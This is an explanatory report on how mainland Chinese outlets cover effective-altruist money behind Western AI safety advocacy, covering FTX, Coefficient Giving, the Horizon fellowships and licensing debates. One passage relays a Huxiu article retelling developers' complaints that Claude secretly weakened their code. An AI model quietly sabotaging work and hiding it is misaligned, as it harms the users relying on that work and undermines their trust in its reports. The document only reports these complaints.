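# Chinese coverage of effective-altruist funding behind Western AI safety advocacy

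## Effective altruism, its donors and the Chinese outlets that report on them

Effective altruism (EA, 有效利他主义) is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Reducing AI risk is now one of its main causes. A few wealthy donors close to the movement pay for much of the Western work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Outlets in mainland China have reported on this money, and much of their reporting dates from August to November 2026. Some writers conclude that AI safety is an ideological lobby, and others conclude that it is a business.

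### From mosquito nets to AI

The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, presents EA as a way of thinking that combines "compassion and care" with evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible. A critic, Shultz (2026), quotes that wording in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. The name "effective altruism" followed in 2011.

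Effective altruists compare whole causes before they compare charities. Coefficient Giving (2025), a large grantmaker close to the movement, judges a cause by its importance (how many suffer, and how badly), its neglectedness (how little money it already receives) and its tractability (how much difference more money would make). Lead poisoning scores well on all three. It causes around a million deaths a year, about as many as tuberculosis, yet until recently philanthropists spent $10–15 million a year on it, under 1% of what they spent on tuberculosis or malaria. The problem is also tractable. After Bangladesh's food regulator acted against lead in turmeric, blood lead levels there fell by roughly 30%.

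The same arithmetic gives a very different answer when it includes future people. Longtermism is the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trillion people will live if humanity survives this century, and that a grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. In expectation the grant saves a million lives, which few mosquito-net programmes could match. The estimate is weak because nobody can measure the reduction in risk. Coefficient Giving concedes that formal cost-effectiveness analysis is less illuminating for goals of this kind, and that its staff then rely more on qualitative comparison. A donor's judgement therefore counts for more in AI safety than in malaria, and much of the criticism of the money starts from this reliance on judgement.

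One can worry about AI without being a longtermist. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen write that in 2016 their organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, estimated at least a 10% chance that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution would arrive by 2036, within the lifetime of most people now alive. They also argue that charity has a role because companies have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety.

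Chinese readers can find a fair account of this change in 钛媒体's *AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？* ("The philosophy behind AI safety: how does effective altruism influence Silicon Valley?"), the text of a podcast interview from November 2026. The guest, a technology journalist called Afra, divides the movement's history into four periods. In the first, the "mosquito-net period", the movement focused on measurable good. Around 2015 it turned to long-range planning, its money and institutions grew, and its attention moved to threats to humanity's survival. In the third period, trust in the movement collapsed when the fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed. In the present period, effective altruists work inside the leading AI companies and fund safety research and policy groups.

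Afra's date of 2015 matches Coefficient Giving's account, which dates its first AI safety grants to that year. But "turn" is a little too strong, because the older causes kept their funding. Coefficient Giving still lists malaria vaccines and lead among its main work, and the outside donors it advises have given more than $300 million, mostly to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising*.

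The Rationalists are a different group from effective altruists, though many people belong to both. They are the online and Bay Area community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, which he launched in 2009. Their main interest is in reasoning well, by holding beliefs as probabilities and revising them when evidence comes in. They took up the risk of AI catastrophe early. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute was founded in 2000, nine years before Giving What We Can.

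Effective altruists and Rationalists differ mostly in what they want to do about their beliefs. Effective altruists try to move money and careers towards the causes they rank highest, which brings them to Washington. The Rationalists, in Afra's telling, are more easygoing (佛系) and have little interest in influence; they write blogs and novels and argue about mathematics and AI. This is one acquaintance's impression, and Afra also says the boundary is blurred. The two groups share Lighthaven, a campus of six or seven houses in Berkeley, and several of Afra's friends who are effective altruists by any outward sign say they are not.

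### The donors and the bodies they fund

Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, give money away through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving is a separate organisation that finds and recommends grants, and Good Ventures is its main funding partner.

Coefficient Giving grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007 by Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two employees of the hedge fund Bridgewater. In 2011, GiveWell and Good Ventures began a joint project that they later called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 because it now advises many donors, whereas it once worked mainly for one couple. By then it had directed over $4 billion across all its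 causes. Chinese articles may refer to the same grantmaker as 开放慈善 (Open Philanthropy) or Coefficient Giving.

It became interested in AI only later. *了不起的盖茨比* ("The Great Gatsby", 2026), a hostile article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that in 2012 Karnofsky published a long essay explaining why GiveWell would not fund Yudkowsky's institute. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was among those who commented on the draft. The article includes this even though it fits poorly with the article's picture of a single network with a single creed.

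Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype, is the other donor whose name recurs. He became a main backer of Yudkowsky's institute around 2008 and led Anthropic's first large investment round, worth $124 million, in May 2021. Like Tallinn, Moskovitz both donates to AI safety and was an early investor in Anthropic. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, written for grantmakers, suspects that both men are "pretty leveraged into AI" but gives no figures for either.

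METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the AI companies that tests their models or reviews their safety claims. Berger and Oehlsen also credit it with helping to develop "if-then" safety policies, under which a company promises to add a given safeguard if its model reaches a given ability.

Critics who connect these facts often allege regulatory capture (监管俘获), in which rules meant to protect the public come to serve the firms or groups that shaped them. In the textbook case, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided from 1938 which airlines could fly between states, and it let in no new major carrier in the forty years before Congress deregulated the industry. Passengers paid higher fares, and the established airlines faced little competition. Critics make a similar charge about AI, arguing that safety rules would burden Anthropic's rivals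 more than Anthropic.

### The Chinese outlets

Chinese coverage here means coverage by mainland outlets. Newspapers in Taipei or Hong Kong may write about the same donors in Chinese, but their editors work under different laws and for different readers, so their articles don't show what mainland outlets publish.

Much of the mainland material first appears on WeChat, the messaging app that most Chinese people use. *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, from the English-language China newsletter ChinaTalk, likens WeChat's "official accounts" to a Substack inside the app. Anyone can open one and send articles to subscribers, and ministries, companies, state newspapers and lone bloggers all do. Readers therefore can't tell from a WeChat link alone whose view an article represents.

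Commercial technology media make up the largest group. QbitAI (量子位) is a start-up that covers AI for a broad readership, and ifanr (爱范儿) writes about consumer technology. TMTPost (钛媒体) is strongest on entrepreneurs and big technology firms, and ChinaTalk credits it with a solid record of journalism. Huxiu (虎嗅) publishes business and technology articles, many by outside writers.

Among political commentary accounts, 心智观察所 (roughly, "Mind Observatory") has written most fully about EA. Its series 起底Anthropic ("Digging up Anthropic") includes the Gatsby article. The byline on Huxiu (虎嗅网) gives the account's name but does not identify the people behind it. The account usually writes about technology and the rivalry between China and the United States, and it can be careful on those subjects. *兰德想预测中国光刻机的未来，但它问错了问题* (2026) ("RAND wants to predict the future of China's lithography machines, but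 it asked the wrong question"), published on Huxiu, examined the American think tank's forecasts of Chinese chipmaking equipment. It sided with six experts who gave China a 10% chance of mass-producing the most advanced machines by 2030, against eighty lay forecasters who gave it 45%. A propagandist would be unlikely to choose the lower number. The Anthropic series is much less careful. It likens the Bay Area network to an occult racist order in Vienna before the First World War, citing similarities in mood and organisation as evidence.

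Podcasts allow more room for disagreement. 硅谷101 ("Silicon Valley 101"), the podcast Afra appeared on, invites guests who know the people involved. Afra had returned from two conferences in the field two weeks earlier and gave a first-hand account of them, which is rare in this coverage.

State media, such as the news agency Xinhua and the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, belong to the party-state and come closest to an official view. Huxiu and TMTPost are commercial sites whose editors work under censorship, so their articles show views that the authorities tolerate but may not share.

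### One article, many links

Chinese sites often republish one another's articles. 心智观察所 published its Gatsby article on WeChat under the title "起底Anthropic（三）了不起的盖茨比". Huxiu republished it on 22 November 2026, adding a short summary at the top and dropping the series name from the headline. Huxiu kept a line near the start naming the WeChat account, but the page's metadata for search engines lists Huxiu as the author. Anyone relying on that metadata will credit the wrong outlet, and a search for the WeChat title may miss the Huxiu copy.

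The 硅谷101 interview reached TMTPost in a similar way, through a section for outside contributors. Other articles are republished more widely, and the same text can appear on the portals Sina and ifeng and on the venture-capital site pedaily. Three such links are one report, so counting links overstates how many Chinese writers hold a view. Readers can avoid this by finding the line that names the original account and counting that account once.

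Much of the coverage also has an English original. ChinaTalk describes the feed of one popular account, AI Era (新智元), as partly repackaged stories from Western technology media. Outlets can change a story when they retell it, sometimes for political reasons. When the business site 36Kr translated an article by Zilan Qian on AI companions, it cut the section that tied Beijing's regulation of "AI boyfriends" to the falling birth rate. It also changed the "Great Firewall", the system that blocks foreign websites, to the "Great Wall". Qian suspects that some of the cuts were made for length, and the article was not about EA, but the changes are a reason to compare translations with their originals.

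The podcast shows how a claim can change without censorship. On 14 September 2026 Kevin Bass, whom the host calls an independent researcher, posted what Bass described as an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass (2026) wrote that Amodei "proposes" METR as an evaluator, that Moskovitz had put Anthropic stock into Good Ventures, and that the stock had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about sixteen months. Bass also called for a Congressional investigation. The host, 泓君 (Hongjun), condenses this into one question, describing METR as the body that Anthropic has "arranged" (安排) to audit it and Moskovitz as holding the stock personally. 泓君 omits Good Ventures, the dollar figures and the call for an investigation. Bass wrote that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll", whereas 泓君 suggests more mildly that its work may be tied to Anthropic's commercial interests. The Chinese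 text also includes a rebuttal absent from Bass's post, Afra's reply that the story is a conspiracy theory.

In September the US Department of War posted the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". The podcast's introduction translates the slogan exactly, but further down the same page Afra recalls it as a statement that America will certainly not turn into EA.

Other writers add Chinese material of their own. 虎嗅网's *Claude现在是赛博田柯宇* (2026), which Huxiu took from the WeChat account 动察Beating, retells English-speaking developers' complaints that Anthropic's model Claude secretly weakened their code. The title calls Claude a "cyber Tian Keyu", after a former intern whom ByteDance accused of sabotaging its AI training. The article opens with a similar complaint from a researcher in China, and it mocks effective altruism with a Chinese pun that changes 有效利他 ("effectively benefiting others")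 to 有效排他 ("effectively excluding others"). An earlier piece from the same account, 虎嗅网's *禁止虐待Claude* (2026) ("Abusing Claude is forbidden"), links Anthropic staff's fears about AI to their EA beliefs.

### The views in the coverage

Some writers for Chinese outlets argue that the FTX fraud discredited effective altruism and the money it gives, while others argue that a few billionaires bought themselves a lobby in Washington. Some blame ideology for the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Others treat warnings of AI catastrophe, which Chinese media often label AI末日论 ("AI doom talk"), as a business that serves the companies issuing them. 心智观察所 presents AI safety as the creed of a closed community. Other writers see the real contest as geopolitical, a struggle over discourse power (话语权), which is the ability to set the concepts and rules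 by which others judge an issue, and so to define which AI counts as dangerous. Several of these views depend on whether the donors in fact decide what the safety organisations find.

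## The view that FTX discredited the movement and its money

Until November 2022 the most celebrated donor in effective altruism was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had promised to give away almost all of his fortune. He was secretly spending his customers' money. Critics think this discredits the movement as well as him. Its leaders had known him for ten years, vouched for him and planned their giving around his billions, so critics argue that nobody should rely on their judgement or their institutions. He also put $500 million into Anthropic, which in the critics' view means that a company famous for its concern with safety grew on stolen funds. They therefore see no reason to trust the same people's warnings of AI catastrophe or the research they pay for.

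American critics have stated this view most bluntly. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the movement "a dangerous cult" and begins the case against it with Bankman-Fried. Strom (2026) makes the charge in the title of *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*. Two Chinese retellings from November 2026 cover much of the same material in milder terms.

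### MacAskill and Bankman-Fried

By Torres's account, William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had lunch with Bankman-Fried in 2012. Bankman-Fried was then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and unsure what to do with his life. MacAskill suggested "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the pay. Blockworks' *Ineffective Altruist* quotes a flattering profile from Sequoia, an investment firm that backed FTX, in which Bankman-Fried resolves to get "filthy rich, for charity's sake".

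Sam Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street, worked for a time at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and FTX in 2019. Hoffower (2022) reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried was an effective altruism evangelist* that Bankman-Fried recruited from the movement and that MacAskill approached him about donations in 2021.

In a May 2022 blog post reviewing the movement's finances, MacAskill wrote, "The primary update comes from the success of FTX," a passage quoted in Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022). He put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion and warned that crypto assets are volatile, but the warning did not cover Bankman-Fried's conduct. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers charity, had Bankman-Fried on its podcast as a model of an ambitious career,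 and the host introduced him as the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects.

Torres goes further and accuses MacAskill and others of lying about how modestly Bankman-Fried lived. Bankman-Fried flew on private jets, lived in a $35 million penthouse and owned $300 million of property in the Bahamas. In early 2022 MacAskill also privately messaged Elon Musk to propose that Musk and Bankman-Fried buy Twitter together. The messages are good evidence that MacAskill vouched for a man he had not checked. The luxury alone doesn't show that anyone lied, because that depends on what each person knew.

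### The Future Fund and the Anthropic stake

Bankman-Fried's money reached AI work by two routes that critics often conflate, one of which was charity. *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, 2022) introduced the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give out $100 million that year. Its aims included the safe development of AI, protection against catastrophic biological risks, better institutions and economic growth. According to Inside Philanthropy, the fund gave over $190 million, some of it for AI, and observers had expected it to supply up to 40% of all longtermist grants in 2022. Its team, including MacAskill, resigned when FTX failed.

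The other route, an investment, was much larger. In October 2021 Alameda put $500 million into Anthropic for about 13.5% of the company, a stake that shrank as Anthropic raised more money. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, writes that mutual acquaintances introduced Bankman-Fried to Dario Amodei shortly after Amodei left OpenAI, and that both worried about powerful AI. Anthropic then had about forty employees and had not yet released Claude.

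In November 2022 a report on Alameda's balance sheet frightened FTX's customers into withdrawing their deposits. The run exposed a shortfall of about $8 billion, and FTX filed for bankruptcy. Prosecutors later established that FTX had secretly passed customers' deposits to Alameda, which spent them on risky trades, start-ups, houses and political donations. The $500 million for Anthropic came from the same deposits. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy. Truthdig's *The Grift Brothers* records that a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison on 28 March 2024 and ordered him to pay $11 billion.

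FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold its entire stake in Anthropic in 2024 to repay creditors. The first sale brought in $880 million and the second, two months later, $452 million. Anthropic's later rise in value therefore enriched the buyers, not Bankman-Fried.

### How Chinese outlets told it

Before FTX collapsed, at least one Chinese outlet repeated admiring coverage of Sam Bankman-Fried (SBF). *Bloomberg publishes a special feature on SBF* (2022), published that April by the crypto news site ChainCatcher (链捕手), relays an American portrait of a billionaire altruist who planned to donate 99% of his wealth. The headline and summary cover his giving and his ambitions for FTX but don't mention AI.

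Five web searches in Chinese for reports from November 2022 and from 2023 found none. But the search index returned almost nothing but English pages, so mainland outlets may well have covered the fraud at length. It is unclear whether they treated it as a cryptocurrency story or linked it to AI safety. They could have made that link, since *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022) made it in *Wired* within weeks of the bankruptcy.

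The fullest Chinese account of FTX's stake in Anthropic dates from 14 November 2026, the week before Anthropic's shares began trading. 虎嗅网 republished it from the WeChat account of 投资界 (PEdaily), a venture-capital site, under the title 史上最遗憾一笔投资 ("The most regrettable investment in history"). The writer, 陈佳 (Chen Jia), says outright that Anthropic's largest early funding came from a notorious fraud, and refers to the "packaging" (包装) of effective altruism around Bankman-Fried. But Chen draws no conclusion about AI safety. The regret in the title is that FTX's creditors sold shares for $1.336 billion that would have been worth more than $30 billion at the flotation.

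Chen Jia then adds Chinese examples. The property developer Country Garden (碧桂园) sold its stake in the memory-chip maker CXMT (长鑫科技) to raise cash and missed a paper gain of over 40 billion yuan. The drone maker DJI nearly bought about 16.9% of the robot company Unitree (宇树), but the payment failed. The comparison makes Bankman-Fried look like one more unlucky investor. Chen Jia suggests that if he had had a few more years, he could have put the money back and carried on as a philanthropist. But the money belonged to FTX's customers, whatever it earned. The figures don't support the suggestion either, since customers wanted $8 billion in November 2022 and FTX's stake sold for only a sixth of that eighteen months later.

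Chen Jia's Chinese article is more accurate about the sale than Grigera Naón's American one. Grigera Naón reports that Jane Street spent $1.34 billion on the shares, which is roughly what all the buyers paid together. Chen Jia, citing bankruptcy court documents, reports that Jane Street spent $100 million and that the Abu Dhabi investor ATIC was the largest buyer in the first sale, at $500 million. Chen Jia is less careful about effective altruism, calling Amodei one of its devotees (拥趸) without adding that he now distances himself from it. Chen Jia also describes the movement as chiefly concerned with pandemics and runaway AI, and doesn't mention its funding of mosquito nets.

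The podcast 硅谷101 comes closer to the critics' view. Its guest Afra, in 钛媒体, divides the movement's history into four stages. Afra treats Bankman-Fried as the most extreme symbol of the second, longtermist stage, and his fall as the start of the third, in which the movement's reputation collapsed. Afra blames MacAskill for misjudging people, for shielding (庇护) Bankman-Fried, and for still not reflecting enough on the affair, but gives no example of the shielding. The charge fits the years before FTX collapsed, when MacAskill was recommending Bankman-Fried to others, better than the weeks afterward, when MacAskill publicly condemned the fraud.

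Afra also concludes from a 2022 *New Yorker* profile of MacAskill that Bankman-Fried may have been one of the decisive causes of the turn to longtermism. This is doubtful, because Afra places the turn around 2015, before Bankman-Fried founded Alameda or FTX. His billions later expanded a programme that others had already begun.

The podcast's history partly contradicts the idea that FTX finished the movement. Its third stage also includes OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, in the same month that FTX failed. A danger that effective altruists and Rationalists had discussed among themselves suddenly drew wide interest. This improved the movement's reputation for having noticed AI early, even as FTX damaged its reputation for judging people. Afra therefore says the period brought the movement both disgrace and publicity, and made it the school of thought that *The Economist* now ranks among the century's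 most important.

### What the fraud is evidence of

The fraud counts heavily against the leaders' judgement of Bankman-Fried, whom they knew well. Professional investors such as Sequoia and SoftBank also backed FTX, but effective altruists had information that the investors may have lacked. Many of Alameda's early employees, some of them from the movement, had left after quarrels with Bankman-Fried over risk management and business ethics. The movement had no safe way to pass on such warnings. Oliver Habryka, of the Rationalist forum LessWrong, had concerns about FTX but felt too intimidated to share them widely, which he now counts among the worst mistakes of his career.

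FTX's collapse also counts against the movement's governance. A field that expects up to 40% of its grants from one recently made fortune has a reason not to look closely at where the money came from. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) quotes a pseudonymous critic, Sven Rone, who made this point in September 2022, two months before the collapse. Rone wrote that relying on the very rich created conflicts with the movement's commitment to critical thought, and that an attack on Bankman-Fried's image could tarnish the whole movement.

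It is harder to say whether the movement's ideas caused the fraud. *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles* (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022) reports that Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's other major donor, blamed those ideas. The suspected cause is expected-value reasoning, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Most people grow more cautious as they get richer, because a second billion changes their lives less than the first. Someone who plans to give everything away may reason that the second billion saves as many lives as the first, and so accept any bet with a positive average return.

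Repeated bets of this kind end badly. Suppose a donor repeatedly stakes an entire fortune on a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it all. Each round raises the expected fortune by 2%, so after ten rounds it is about 22% higher than at the start. But the chance of having any money left is 0.51^10, or about one in 840. The expected fortune grows only because that small chance comes with 1,024 times the original sum.

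Reasoning like this can explain recklessness but doesn't by itself explain theft, since the donor in the example bets his own money. The Week's *What crypto’s collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism* reports that MacAskill drew a similar line in November 2022, writing that earning to give "in no way justifies fraud". Torres counters that MacAskill's own academic work discusses earning to give at what MacAskill called "immoral organizations", so the doctrine already let good consequences excuse some wrongdoing, and a follower might misjudge how much. This is a fair objection to how MacAskill taught the idea, but it is weak evidence of what Bankman-Fried was thinking.

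Whether advanced AI is dangerous depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them, and the FTX fraud is not evidence about either. Yudkowsky's institute had made the problem its focus by about 2005, long before FTX existed. The fraud does matter for claims that outsiders have to take on trust, such as a grantmaker's opinion that one AI project reduces the risk more than another. Outsiders have good reason to ask for the reasoning behind such opinions when they come from people who misjudged their main donor so badly.

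Gebru, a computer scientist, makes a different argument, which does not depend on FTX having been dishonest. She writes that effective altruism was driving AI research and creating a race to build harmful systems "in the name of 'AI safety'". Bankman-Fried's largest contribution to AI safety, his stake in Anthropic, fits her argument because Anthropic builds frontier models. That contribution was more than twice what the Future Fund gave to all its causes combined.

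### The reply, and the hiring of Caroline Ellison

The movement's organisations did not defend Bankman-Fried. On 17 November 2022, 80,000 Hours wrote in a note added to its interview that, "to say the least", it no longer endorsed him as an example. Some sympathisers disowned him altogether, as in Raw Story's *Sam Bankman-Fried is not an effective altruist*. That is too convenient, because he took up his career on MacAskill's advice and the movement praised him until the week his company failed.

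*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published by eNCA, says that the movement grew steadily until 2022 and that FTX then damaged it badly. But Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in the report, "We're on an up right now", citing attendance at an October conference in New York. He adds that global health has for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI.

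Critics dispute that the movement has recovered its balance. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) calculates that in 2025 Coefficient Giving put nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million into long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million into global health. Robinson may still be right, because he was speaking of the whole movement over many years, while *Jacobin*'s figures cover one grantmaker in one year. But the figures suggest that AI safety still depends on a single large funder, as Rone complained in 2022. Scharpf's *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (2026) revives an older charge that rich people use philanthropy to clean their reputations.

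The sharpest recent dispute concerns Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, pleaded guilty to her part in the fraud and served a prison sentence. On 11 September 2026 Manifund, a charity that channels money to AI safety and other effective altruist causes, announced that it had hired her. Chen and Carol (2026) disclose in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* that she started a work trial on 13 July and dealt with the charity's users for two months under the name "Carol". Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, apologised for this "minor deception" but defended it as common practice for people with famous names.

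Chen argued that Ellison had admitted her faults and deserved a second chance. She had also built a useful tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions worth five or six figures. He also wrote of a "keen debt" to the Future Fund, which had paid for the retreat that drew him into the movement and whose methods Manifund still copies. This was awkward because Manifund was then in dispute with FTX over $1.5 million, as Piancey (2026) reported in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*.

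The first replies under the announcement were hostile. Cate Hall called the appointment "truly terrible judgment" that would hurt other effective altruist organisations as well. Another reader noticed that most of Chen's reasons were personal, and asked whether Manifund had advertised the job or considered anyone else. Chen had wondered beforehand whether the appointment might "blow up quite badly". Toon (2026) reports in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* that it had done so by 23 September.

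Forgiving Ellison is defensible, and Manifund publishes its accounts and code so that outsiders can check her work. The secrecy is harder to defend, because Manifund handles other people's money and its donors did not know for two months that a convicted fraudster was working on its systems. They found out only after Chen had given her a permanent job.

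## The view that billionaires bought a lobby in Washington

In the autumn of 2023, Congress was considering how to regulate AI, but few of its staff understood the technology. That October, Brendan Bordelon, who covers tech lobbying for the American news site *Politico*, reported that a grantmaker with billionaire backers was supplying some of the missing expertise. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) traced money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through the grantmaker, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), to congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

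Critics have concluded from this reporting that a few donors have too much say over which dangers lawmakers worry about. Some go further and say the donors want rules to protect the AI companies they have invested in. Bordelon's evidence for the influence is good, but the evidence for the motive is much weaker.

### How the money reached Congress

Open Philanthropy reached Congress through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that it "effectively created" in 2022, as Bordelon put it. Horizon recruits specialists in AI and biotechnology, trains them and places them in government offices or think tanks. Fellows work under the host office's staff, but Horizon, not the office, pays their salaries, as a 1970 law permits. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group, and by October 2023 it was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows.

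Several Horizon fellows worked for the senators with the most influence over AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three lieutenants on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had just announced a plan to license AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

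The fellows' influence is harder to determine. Open Philanthropy's website listed "drafting legislation" among their tasks, and photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI show at least two of them there. But Young's spokesperson told Bordelon that the fellow in Young's office had little to do with AI policy, and an aide to the Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on a law about computer chips and science funding. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

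Two think tanks received $112.5 million in four grants, nearly forty times the sum for the first Horizon fellows. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, got $55 million from Open Philanthropy before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The RAND Corporation, which has long advised the US government, got $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May to study biosecurity.

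Jason Matheny has held posts at most of these institutions. He was CSET's founding director, then oversaw policy on technology and national security in the Biden White House, and then became RAND's chief executive, with discretion over both of its grants. In September 2023 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. RAND's spokesperson said that RAND had reviewed the appointment for conflicts of interest and that Matheny had no financial stake.

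Several people at these think tanks recommended licensing, under which a company would need the government's permission to work on the most advanced AI. Matheny recommended it to a House committee. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose research Open Philanthropy had supported with a 2020 grant, also argued for it. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, another billionaire's group of policy organisations, and wrote that about forty congressional staffers already had it. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said this was because the draft was unfinished.

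Lawmakers were listening, and after Alstott and others testified to a Senate panel that September, Senator Mitt Romney said that they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought that Congress would consider AI seriously only once. His objection, which would hold even if every donor were sincere, was that if lawmakers used that one chance to focus on extinction, they would never get to biased algorithms, misinformation or privacy.

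A week later, Matsakis (2023) reported much the same in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, counting several well-funded AI think tanks that had appeared in the capital within months, most of them linked to effective altruism. But the phrase "took over Washington" in *Politico*'s headline goes further than Bordelon's article, and a dozen fellows cannot run a Congress with thousands of staff.

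### Who would gain from licensing

Bordelon also listed the network's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016. The next year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Moskovitz later invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, a senior Open Philanthropy officer, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario.

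Critics infer regulatory capture from these ties, arguing that the rules would serve the companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that only a few firms could cope with a licensing regime, which therefore "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that the rules would apply only to the most powerful models, so they would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but not start-ups and independent researchers.

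Raji and Levine have different competitors in mind. If, hypothetically, a licence costs $10 million in tests and paperwork, a company that spends $10 billion a year could easily afford it, while a start-up with $20 million would lose half its money. Exempting smaller models spares the start-up, as Levine says. But if the start-up grows and tries to build a frontier model, it has to pay, and the regulator may also refuse it a licence. Licensing would therefore protect OpenAI much more from a serious challenger than from small firms.

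A rule can help a company without having been designed to do so, and OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about licensing. Altman urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic had the closest family and financial ties to Open Philanthropy, so Clark's public opposition to the policy that Open Philanthropy's grantees were promoting counts against the view that the grants were a way of lobbying for Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on the Anthropic investment back into philanthropy, and Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company.

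The fellowship's defenders answered a different complaint, about conflicts of interest. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". This confuses a charity with the industry, though the mistake is understandable because one fellow came from OpenAI. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not select people for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Levine added that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing them. Both noted that other bodies, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress.

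These replies are only partly convincing. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also welcomed "ideological diversity" and did not ask for a particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not say how much it had spent on the fellows since the first grant. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a more modest criticism that is difficult to answer. He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from", whatever their motives.

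Horizon outlasted the controversy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), published nearly seven weeks after Bordelon's article, describes Horizon's aim as supplying public servants who understand technology. The advertisement for the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* offers placements of up to two years and a community of more than 85 other fellows and alumni. Zwetsloot told Bordelon that in an ideal world the government would employ such experts itself and the fellowship would be unnecessary.

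### Retellings in English and Chinese

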